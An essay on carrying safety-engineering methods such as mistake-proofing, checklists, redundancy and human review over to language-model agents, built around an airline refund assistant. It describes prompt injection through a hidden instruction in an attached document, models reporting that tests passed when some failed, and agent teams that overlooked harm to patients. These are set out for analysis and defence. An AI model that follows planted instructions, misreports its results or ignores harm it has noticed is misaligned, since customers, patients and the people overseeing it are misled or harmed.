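Engineers can sometimes make a mistake impossible, or at least obvious. The Japanese manufacturing engineer Shigeo Shingo called this *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing. In his best-known example, workers assembling a switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. He had them put two springs in a dish before they started, so a leftover spring showed they had missed one.

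A *forced step* works similarly. If nobody can begin step 5 until step 4 is complete, anyone who skips step 4 finds out at step 5. Swain and Guttmann treat some safeguards of this kind as completely effective. The airline could keep the payment form closed until the booking system has returned the date of the last flight. This is a gate like the one in the earlier sections, and it works equally well whether a person or a model fills in the form.

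Hospitals use bar codes to catch medication errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer warns if they don't match the doctor's order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at one hospital. Errors unrelated to timing occurred in 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. The benefit is limited partly because people find ways around such systems. Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, catalogued 15 kinds of workaround, such as scanning a spare copy of a patient's bar code instead of the wristband. Nurses often had a practical reason, such as a code that wouldn't scan.

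Since every safeguard has gaps, engineers use several. The psychologist James Reason compared them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies his model to a person and an AI checking for the same hazards. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI independently misses 40%, the share missed by both is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$, so adding even a weak AI lowers the share of missed hazards by 12 percentage points.

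That calculation assumes independence, which the paper defends by arguing that people and AI make different kinds of mistake. Under high dependence, the AI would miss $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 70\%$ of the hazards that the person missed. Together they would miss 14% of all hazards, and the gain would be half as large. A person who sees the AI's answer before deciding may well be closer to high dependence than to independence.

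### One checklist, two results

A checklist is a weaker safeguard than a forced step because people can tick a box without doing the work. The most famous successful checklist is the World Health Organization's for surgery. Staff go through its 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, at set points in an operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

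Ontario's government later required hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but they rule out an effect as large as the one in 2009.

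Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average, since about 60% went home the same day. This can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among those who stayed in hospital started at 1.71%, close to the 2009 figure, and fell only to 1.58%. The 2009 study was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes at the eight hospitals may have contributed. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the checklist itself or the change in culture that came with it saved lives.

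Ontario's staff may also have filled in the checklist without following it. Most large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, questioned such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies to match the 2009 results included team training or a wider safety programme. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some special intervention or educational programme, so if training explains the difference, its quality must have mattered.

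The handbook describes the same problem in industry, where Swain and Guttmann saw workers perform several steps and then tick them all off at once. At one plant, technicians ignored the written procedures even though they could lose pay for it, and the problem eased only after the procedures were rewritten with fewer words. An airline that requires an employee to tick "policy checked" before each refund could expect similar trouble.

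### Watching a machine that is usually right

A person who approves a machine's decisions is often a weaker layer of defence than they seem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. Operators have to take over when the machine fails, but by then they are out of practice. They also have to watch for failures, and Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

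Better automation can lead human reviewers to miss a larger share of errors. Suppose the refund assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a day, 1% of them wrong, and the employee who approves them misses 10% of the errors. One wrong refund a day gets through. The airline then switches to a model that gets only 0.1% wrong, so the employee sees about one error a day, stops expecting any, and starts missing half of them. Now one wrong refund gets through every two days, so cutting the model's errors by 90% has only halved the number of wrong refunds approved.

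Experiments have shown such over-trust. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while students whose usually correct aid failed to announce those events responded correctly to only 59%. Expertise reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

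The airline could ask the employee to decide before seeing the assistant's recommendation, though this would lose much of the time the assistant saves. It could also plant some wrong refunds among the real ones, as airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to test them. The airline would then learn what share of errors its employee catches, which it would need for any calculation about checking.

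### How far a model resembles an operator

Many engineers now suggest managing a language model as they would a fallible employee. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) draws on organisation science for advice on how much freedom to give an agent, when to add more agents, and how to supervise them. Pan and colleagues propose giving an agent a written operating procedure, much like a human operator's, that lists the tools it may use, the actions it must not take, the actions that need a person's confirmation, and when it should stop or ask for help.

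A model's error rates are easier to measure than a person's. Swain and Guttmann had to guess many of the error rates for human operators, because nobody could put operators through thousands of emergencies. The airline can test its assistant on thousands of simulated refunds, under any conditions it chooses, before any customer uses it, and fatigue won't affect the results.

The comparison with employees is limited because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If one of fifty employees misreads the rule on completed travel, roughly one in fifty of the affected customers gets the wrong answer, and a colleague may notice the disagreement. If the assistant's model misapplies the rule, nearly all of those customers may get the wrong answer, and other copies of the model may miss the error. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed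 together.

Speed is another difference. Checking 1,000 refunds at two minutes each would take one employee 33 hours, or more than four working days. The airline would probably check only a sample or the largest payments, and the rest would go out unchecked.

Unlike a model, an employee also has a job and a reputation to lose, and so has reason to be careful. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a tribunal held the airline responsible. Pan and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be the accountable safeguard. They would describe its work as carefully as a junior operator's, but limit its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". In practice, the written procedure has to be enforced through permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

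Fowler is uneasy about the common comparison of models to junior colleagues. He finds that models will report that all tests have passed when some have failed, and suggests that a junior engineer who kept doing this would soon have to answer to the personnel department. Reprimanding a model may achieve nothing, because a correction made in one conversation doesn't affect the next unless developers store it, add it to the prompt or retrain the model. Unlike a memo to staff, a corrected prompt reaches every copy at once, but it can also cause regressions in all of them.

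### Agents that leave safety to someone else

Researchers have tested one idea from the study of human error, *diffusion of responsibility*, directly on models. The idea is that people are less likely to act when they believe others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

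Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether diffusion of responsibility was the reason. In their main task, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because catching 95% of the cases in the test set costs at least \$1,445 per patient. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other.

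With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An airline that tested only a single agent would therefore have learned little about how a team of them would perform.

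Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, the single agent outscored teams on the sepsis task by an average of 24 points, and by 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts even when they saw harm that a single agent would have tried to fix.

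Most of the obvious remedies the researchers tried did not reliably close the gap. These included having the agents review each other's work, adding dedicated reviewers, having the manager review everything, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems across the whole system. It also did not reliably help to tell every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety, or to require agents to refer concerns to the manager. A group chat helped two of the models on the sepsis task but was unreliable on the recommender.

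Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. It raised the team's sepsis score by an average of 26 points, though the gain varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work, and it raised the score by 32 points. The specification alone raised the score by 15 points, although agents were no more likely to test the program or discover harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made agents more cautious within their own parts of the work. On a separate set of consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit with the model that showed the clearest gap.

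The evidence for the mechanism is good on the sepsis task but weaker on the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. Because the two goals conflicted, a program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score. The study measures how far teams depart from a single agent's balance between the goals, which may not be the right balance.

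An airline that divides its refund assistant among several agents could still reasonably put one agent in charge of the whole decision, with the power to stop a payment. This would help with errors that nobody looked for. But if every agent runs on the same model and misreads the fare rule the same way, the lead agent will probably misread it too.

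## The case that language models do not fit these methods

Engineers who rely on tolerances, redundancy or checklists need to know something about the parts or people involved, such as a distribution, an error rate or a checkable limit. Sceptics doubt that developers can know such things about a language model, or that the knowledge stays true long enough to be useful.

### Products that accept anything

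Gian Segato worked at Replit, whose AI agent builds software, and later announced that he was joining Anthropic. His *Building AI Products In The Probabilistic Era* (2025) describes an ordinary product as a function from known inputs to expected results. For example, when somebody asks Uber for a ride, a car should come. Developers know every such action in advance, so they can test each one and aim for 100% success. A product built on a language model accepts any text, and each reply is one draw from a range of possible replies.

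Segato writes that language models are "discovered, not engineered", and even their makers don't know everything they can do. Engineers understand the internet and spacecraft, by contrast, because they designed them. When Replit changed its prompt or its model, its agent gained abilities that nobody had planned, such as making games. A team can't write tests for an ability it doesn't know about, so it may later break that ability without noticing. Success is also hard to measure, because a long conversation with the agent may mean either that the user is making progress or that they are stuck on a bug.

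He wants teams to work more like scientists, sampling real use, testing hypotheses and accepting some unpredictability. He thinks adding more and more constraints to make the product perfectly reliable would ruin it, because more control eventually means less intelligence. That makes sense for a tool meant to build almost anything, but an airline doesn't need a refund assistant that can make games, and would happily give up flexibility for correct refunds.

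Several readers on Hacker News thought Segato had exaggerated the novelty. One pointed out that the designers of internet protocols assumed randomness and kept it from reaching the next layer. Another objected to his example of a question without a correct answer, "should I leave him?", because questions in physics and mathematics do have correct answers. A defender replied that programming languages have formal rules for working out what a program will do, and that language models have nothing similar.

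Breunig found Segato's essay and potatolicious's comment about engineering persuasive. In response to Khattab's comparison with network requests, he argued that networks vary less than models do, and that many developers had left even network problems to somebody else. He also called the uncertainty "a moving target", because it changes with the application and the model. The airline can't assume that another company's measurements of a model apply to refunds, whereas a builder can use the same published figures for a grade of steel on many projects.

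The argument against borrowing methods from other fields has four premises, and each undermines a different method. If nobody can state the wanted behaviour, engineers have nothing to verify against. If a model fails systematically, redundancy doesn't help because its copies fail the same way. If every repair can change behaviour elsewhere, patching may never finish. And if some users want the system to fail, its past performance doesn't reliably predict how it will perform.

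### Nobody can write down everything the assistant should do

Machine learning is useful mainly where programmers can't write the behaviour they want as ordinary code, as Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Suppose a customer tells the refund assistant that her father is in hospital, and asks whether to book a flight now or wait. The fare rules don't determine what the assistant should tell her. Waiting might save her money, because the bereavement fare applies only after a death, but flying now might let her see him.

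However, a team can prohibit particular harms precisely without describing good behaviour completely, although it has to think of each harm first. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example from automated driving. One requirement is that the car take the "appropriate" lane for a turn, which leaves a lot to judgement. A safety requirement derived from it is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The airline could similarly require that the assistant never promise a fare the policy excludes, whatever else it tells the woman whose father is ill.

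### Failures that have a cause

Khlaaf objects to applying hardware methods to AI. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance when struck by radiation, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw causes the failure whenever the right conditions occur. She argues that treating such failures as random doesn't help engineers find the flaw. She also considers failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) unsuitable for AI. In FMEA, engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. She argues that this focus on parts misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

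If the assistant reads the date 05/11 as May 11 when a British customer meant 5 November, it will probably make the same mistake with every customer who writes dates that way, and a second copy of the assistant will probably make it too.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why engineers still need probability here. They don't know which inputs trigger a systematic fault, or which inputs customers will send. Engineers describe expected use with an *operational profile*, which gives the probability $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ of each request $x$. Zhao's formula covers a deterministic program, which either fails on a given request or doesn't. For a language model, let $q(x)$ be the probability that it fails on $x$. Then

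$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,q(x).$$

If the assistant always misreads day-first dates and makes no other mistakes, its failure rate equals the share of requests that contain such dates, which might be 1% on the airline's American site and 20% on its British site. The failure rate therefore depends on both the assistant and what its customers send. This is a good reply to the claim that statistics don't apply to systematic failures, but it doesn't support the use of redundancy.

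### Repairs that change something else

Sculley and colleagues summed up their experience of maintaining machine-learning systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a trained model starts to behave differently, the influence of all the others may change. Editing a prompt carries a similar risk because the model processes all its instructions together. Suppose a developer adds an instruction telling an airline's assistant not to give bereavement refunds after travel, and the assistant obeys it. The assistant may also start refusing passengers who are owed a refund after travel because they paid for business class and had to fly in economy.

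Segato recommends that teams adopting a new model discard every assumption about how the old one behaved. Replit rewrote its whole product in under three weeks when it moved from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7.

Programmers have always broken some things while fixing others, which is why they keep regression suites. Sculley and colleagues also suggest measuring results separately for different slices of the input. If the airline tracked downgrade refunds as their own category, it would probably notice the new refusals before releasing the prompt. It would still miss problems in categories it hadn't thought of. Segato warns that a team's test cases always lag behind what users do.

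### Customers who want it to fail

A dishonest customer might attach a document containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to approve the claim. Security engineers call this *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing a user's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the customer's document as one stream of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

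Test results from ordinary customers say little about such a person. Suppose that a certain kind of trick works once in 1,000 attempts. Somebody who makes 5,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%,$$

and can then reuse the successful wording or share it.

Zhao concedes that attackers who adapt to defences need not follow the operational profile, and says that security needs its own worst-case argument. Statistical methods are weakest against this premise, so the best reply comes from design. David C recommends deterministic safeguards to limit what the system can do. He also passes on the rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Customers may request refunds but not grant them, so an assistant that has read a customer's attachment could submit a claim, but a gate or an employee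 would have to approve it.

### Old methods, new definitions

Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, agree that AI systems change, act and fail in unfamiliar ways. But they conclude that the classical methods still apply if engineers broaden their definitions of failure, operating conditions and evidence. To illustrate, the table compares a water pump with the refund assistant.

| Term | For a pump | For the refund assistant |
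|---|---|---|
| Function | Moving enough water | Reaching the right decision through sound steps and permitted actions |
| Stress | Heat, vibration, grit | Reworded requests, wrong booking data, tools that stop responding |
| Exposure | Hours of running | Hours of work or number of tool calls |
| Repair | Replacing a worn seal | Retraining the model, revising a policy, tightening a gate |

Under the broader definition of function, Pan and colleagues count it as a failure if the assistant correctly refuses a refund but bases the refusal on a rule it invented, and as a success if it passes a claim made between two flights to an employee because it can't settle the claim itself. The airline would need to limit such referrals, or an assistant that referred every claim would have a perfect record. Unsound reasoning is hard to detect because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may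 be a justification produced after the fact.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. If 1 conversation in 100 contains a clumsy condolence that costs the airline \$1 in goodwill, the expected cost is 1 cent per conversation. If 1 in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund of \$650, the expected cost is 65 cents. This follows existing practice in dangerous industries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how the process industry sets target failure probabilities according to the consequences of failure.

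To show why exposure matters, Pan and colleagues analysed reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's had driven much further. Zoox's rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

Waymo's rate also appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The estimated slope was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 under a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently. But the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what that model predicts. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2.03}$, to about 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. An airline that counts wrong refunds could also understate its standard error, since a single snowstorm might bring in hundreds of similar claims.

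In hardware, *accelerated testing* means exposing a part to harsher conditions than normal so that it fails sooner. With a suitable physical model, engineers can then estimate its life in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues propose stressing an AI system with misleading inputs and faulty tools to learn how its performance degrades and whether it detects failures and recovers from them. They offer no general law for converting the results into a failure rate in service.

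They also recommend FMEA, which Khlaaf rejects. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because their version covers interactions among models, tools, people and other agents as well as faults in single parts. It also lists causes, warning signs and controls for engineers without calculating a failure rate. Khlaaf also wants developers to define the operating conditions. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety unless developers define those conditions.

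Pan and colleagues propose that a team set out its evidence in a written *reliability case*, which also lists the changes that require new evidence. These include changes to the model, its tools and the documents it uses, so the airline could invalidate its results just by editing the policy page that the assistant uses. Zhao would also require new evidence when the customers change or when people change how they grade the answers.

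Zhao illustrates such a claim with an assistant for billing disputes. The company will accept a version only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. In tests of one version, the estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. The company therefore doesn't accept that version, even though its true rate may well be below 2.5%.

The hardest problem for this approach is how often a team must collect new evidence. If Sculley and colleagues are right, nobody can be sure in advance what a change will affect, so the cautious choice is to retest everything after each change. Grading 3,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours, and the airline may want to change the prompt again the following week. The statistics remain valid, but the evidence may go out of date faster than the airline can replace it.

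There is also little field evidence that the approach works for agents. Pan and colleagues say engineers still lack a repository that records agents' failures along with how much the agents were used and under what conditions. Until one exists, they regard their recommended controls on agents' information, memory and actions as sound practice with an unmeasured effect on reliability in service.

### Where the views part

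The four views differ on four questions. Can people specify enough of the desired behaviour to check a model against it, or will the important requirements always emerge too late? Do a model's errors differ enough between runs, or between models, for repeated attempts and independent checks to cancel them out? Does a long series of patches converge on a reliable system, or does each repair break about as much as it fixes? And what can gates, permissions and human reviewers guarantee about the whole system when the model inside it is unpredictable?

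## Can the wanted behaviour be written down?

In most language-model applications, the prompt is the closest thing to a specification. A prompt that developers build one patch at a time can look complete when it isn't, because models often do sensible things that the prompt doesn't specify.

### Requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), such as warning travellers about the weather. A model proposed the requirements from published prompts, possible failures and actual mistakes, and the team kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each test prompt included 10 of the 20. The team checked the outputs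 against all 20, using short programs or a model as grader, which agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as the weather warnings. Most of the airline's important rules are of the second kind, applying for example when a customer has flown one way or bought a ticket in a sale, so a developer who tries the assistant on a few ordinary claims could easily conclude that it needs no further instructions.

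Developers are also poor judges of which requirements a prompt needs to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the test prompt left them out.

This part of the study used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on current models. The nearest newer evidence on unstated requirements is *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which gave 16 models 205 simple requests, each with a hidden constraint such as a privacy boundary. An agent could discover the constraint by exploring its simulated surroundings. The test was meant to be hard, and the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios in February 2026.

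Today's models probably do better, and later ones should guess more of what any sensible person would want. But they have less to go on when a requirement is specific to one organisation. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, point out that people often don't realise they know something, or struggle to put it into words. Knowledge that nobody has written down cannot appear in a model's training text. Developers do train models on written statements of how a model should behave, but those cover general conduct rather than one airline's fare rules.

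### What changes when the model changes

A behaviour that a model shows without being asked can disappear in the next version. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Compliance with an unstated requirement fell by more than 20 points after an update in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A team that never wrote such a requirement down has no test for it, so it may first hear of the change from customers.

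Stating a requirement gives only partial protection. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 points and a statistical test ruled out chance. On 300 prompts that test instruction-following, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5, but almost all of the drop disappeared when the checker ignored surface formatting. A customer reading a refund decision wouldn't notice a formatting error like this, but payment code that expects an exact format might reject the decision.

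### Why not state everything?

Putting every requirement in the prompt can lower compliance. When Yang and colleagues gave models one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements at once, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict with another. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 percentage points.

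An average of 85% sounds tolerable until one asks how often an output meets the whole list. If the model breaks each requirement independently, the two rates give

$$0.987^{19} \approx 0.78, \qquad 0.85^{19} \approx 0.05.$$

Without any loss from crowding, about 78% of outputs would meet all 19 requirements. At the measured rate, about 5% would.

Newer models can follow longer lists, but they also fail once the list is long enough, for the same reason. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of them words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of the essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Assuming independence again, it obeyed each rule 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5% of the time at the first three lengths, so a small decline on each rule, compounded over a longer list, greatly reduced the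 share of essays that obeyed them all.

The assumption of independence is roughly right, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which found that breaking one rule barely predicted breaking another. Vasileva gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time and checked every output with code. GPT-5.5, the strongest model she tested, followed every rule less than half the time when given seven or more, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Her rules were deliberately awkward, such as avoiding a particular letter throughout, and models followed only 71% of them even when given one at a time. Her thresholds therefore don't apply to refund rules, but multiplying the pass rates for individual rules still gives roughly the chance of meeting them all.

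Sometimes instructions contradict each other, so no model could follow them all. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random and found that 15 of the 231 possible pairs were contradictory. For instance, a reply can't be valid JSON, a strict data format, and also contain a section heading. In one case GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, obeyed the one about JSON, and broke four others without warning. Having a model reorganise the list and rank the conflicting instructions raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points, but made no clear difference to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person still has to decide which of two contradictory requirements the product needs.

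Yang and colleagues tried shortening the prompt instead. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements raised Llama 3.3's compliance by an average of 3.8% and cut the prompt's length by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements the model met without being told. However, they also found that a requirement missing from the prompt is more likely to regress when the model changes, and they recommend testing every requirement in the background, whether or not the prompt includes it. This means keeping the specification separate from the prompt. The specification lists everything that matters and changes when the airline wants different behaviour. The prompt contains the instructions the current model needs, so it may change with every model.

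### Specifications for a model that writes code

When a model writes ordinary code, a gap in the specification becomes a fixed behaviour of the program. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested how much detail it takes to prevent this. Seventy-two people who had studied requirements engineering used GPT-4o in ChatGPT to write one of two Python functions. One suggests meeting times around a day's existing events, and the other decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The descriptions were deliberately vague. For example, the meeting function had to respect "typical working hours", but the description didn't give the hours.

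A third of the participants started without a specification. Another third filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a full template, which also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviours, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid results. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Participants then had to add a new requirement, such as starting no meeting after 15:00 on a Friday, and the researchers tested the programs again.

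| | No specification | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Reduction in failures | | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Participants' error in predicting their pass rate | 23 points too high | 6 points too high | 22 points too low |
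| Programs with a regression after the change | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The light template, which resembles the requirements documents many teams write, hardly helped. The full template nearly halved the failures, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The difference between the three groups was large and highly significant in a simple comparison. In a model that adjusted for the task, the full template still roughly halved expected failures, but the result was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

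There is also reason to expect a smaller benefit in practice. The researchers sorted their hidden tests into omitted constraints, broken invariants, edge cases, tie-breaking and unsupported assumptions, and the full template has headings for most of these, so it prompted participants to think about what the tests would check. An airline can't be sure that its template covers the cases its customers will bring. Another limit, which Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge, is that filling in a template makes people think, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the thinking from that of the text.

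Onagh and Nayebi describe regressions under the full template as more frequent but shallower. They were shallower only in comparison with the light template, where the reported averages imply that two programs lost nine tests between them. With either the full template or no specification, affected programs lost about one test each. Programs written from the full template also had more passing tests to lose. Only eight programs in the experiment were affected, so none of these differences is reliable.

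Participants without a specification overestimated their pass rate by 23 points, while those with the full template underestimated it by 22. The paper's further claim that explicit specifications improved developers' calibration, meaning how well they judged their own code, is therefore only partly true, since the error changed direction but barely shrank. Underestimating is probably the better mistake because it leads to more checking, though the checking takes time.

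The tasks took less than an hour, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A current model might supply sensible working hours without help. It would still have to choose among several reasonable answers, and running it repeatedly may not reveal that it made a choice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compared ordinary programming exercises with underspecified versions and found that the models' programs differed in behaviour 2.79 times as much on the underspecified ones. But in one collection of short Python exercises, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model, so comparing them would not have shown a developer that the description was incomplete.

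More detail can also do harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes cases in which deleting a stated limit, for example on the size of the input, made the generated code correct. The limit had led the model to write a clever but buggy optimisation, and without it the model wrote a simpler program that worked. These cases are a reason to test the effect of each added detail, but not to leave out rules the program must obey.

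### Tools sold as specification-driven

Several coding tools now ask for a specification before a model writes any code. In Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), a comparison of three of them, "spec" usually means a structured document in ordinary language that guides a coding agent. Such a document may not be precise enough to check a program against.

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three ways of using a specification. In *spec-first* work, the team writes it for one task and may then discard it. In *spec-anchored* work, the team keeps it and edits it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit the specification and never the code.

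Amazon's tool Kiro has the developer work through three documents. The first lists requirements, each with acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then", the second describes the design, and the third divides the work into tasks. Böckeler found it mostly spec-first. GitHub's Spec Kit also turns a written specification into tasks for an agent, after checking the documents for consistency. GitHub's stated aim is for maintaining software to mean "evolving specifications". The definition used by the company Tessl goes furthest, making specifications the primary product and having agents generate matching code. Böckeler noted that it was often unclear how a team should maintain the specification over time. She tried early versions in September 2025, so the details may have changed.

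There is still little evidence on when these tools help. OrangeLoops' *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026) describes the software company's experiment with Spec Kit and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In about two hours, the agent worked through 195 tasks and generated a working backend and a first version of a mobile app. Testing, debugging, review and stabilisation then took four days. The company didn't build the same app without a specification, so we can't tell whether the specification shortened or lengthened that work. Garg's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) likewise argues that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it.

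Farrag (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. After reviewing 67 sources, he concludes that discipline in writing specifications now limits dependability more than model capability does. But many of those sources measure the effects of coding assistants in general. The direct test of specifications is a four-month pilot in three teams, which Farrag calls illustrative, and it can't support so broad a claim.

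The tools may be best suited to new features, prototypes and one-off jobs. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends writing a specification first in these cases, where it stops the model from guessing and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. An unmaintained specification would not be enough for the airline's refund code, which has to change when the fare rules do.

### Thirty days in the code, ninety in the design

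Specifications, tests and code can stop matching while every automatic check passes. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, Eisele (2026) describes a shopping-cart policy he built with IBM's coding assistant, Bob. He changed a period in the design from 30 days to 90, but the code and the tests still used 30. The tests therefore passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests by an identifier.

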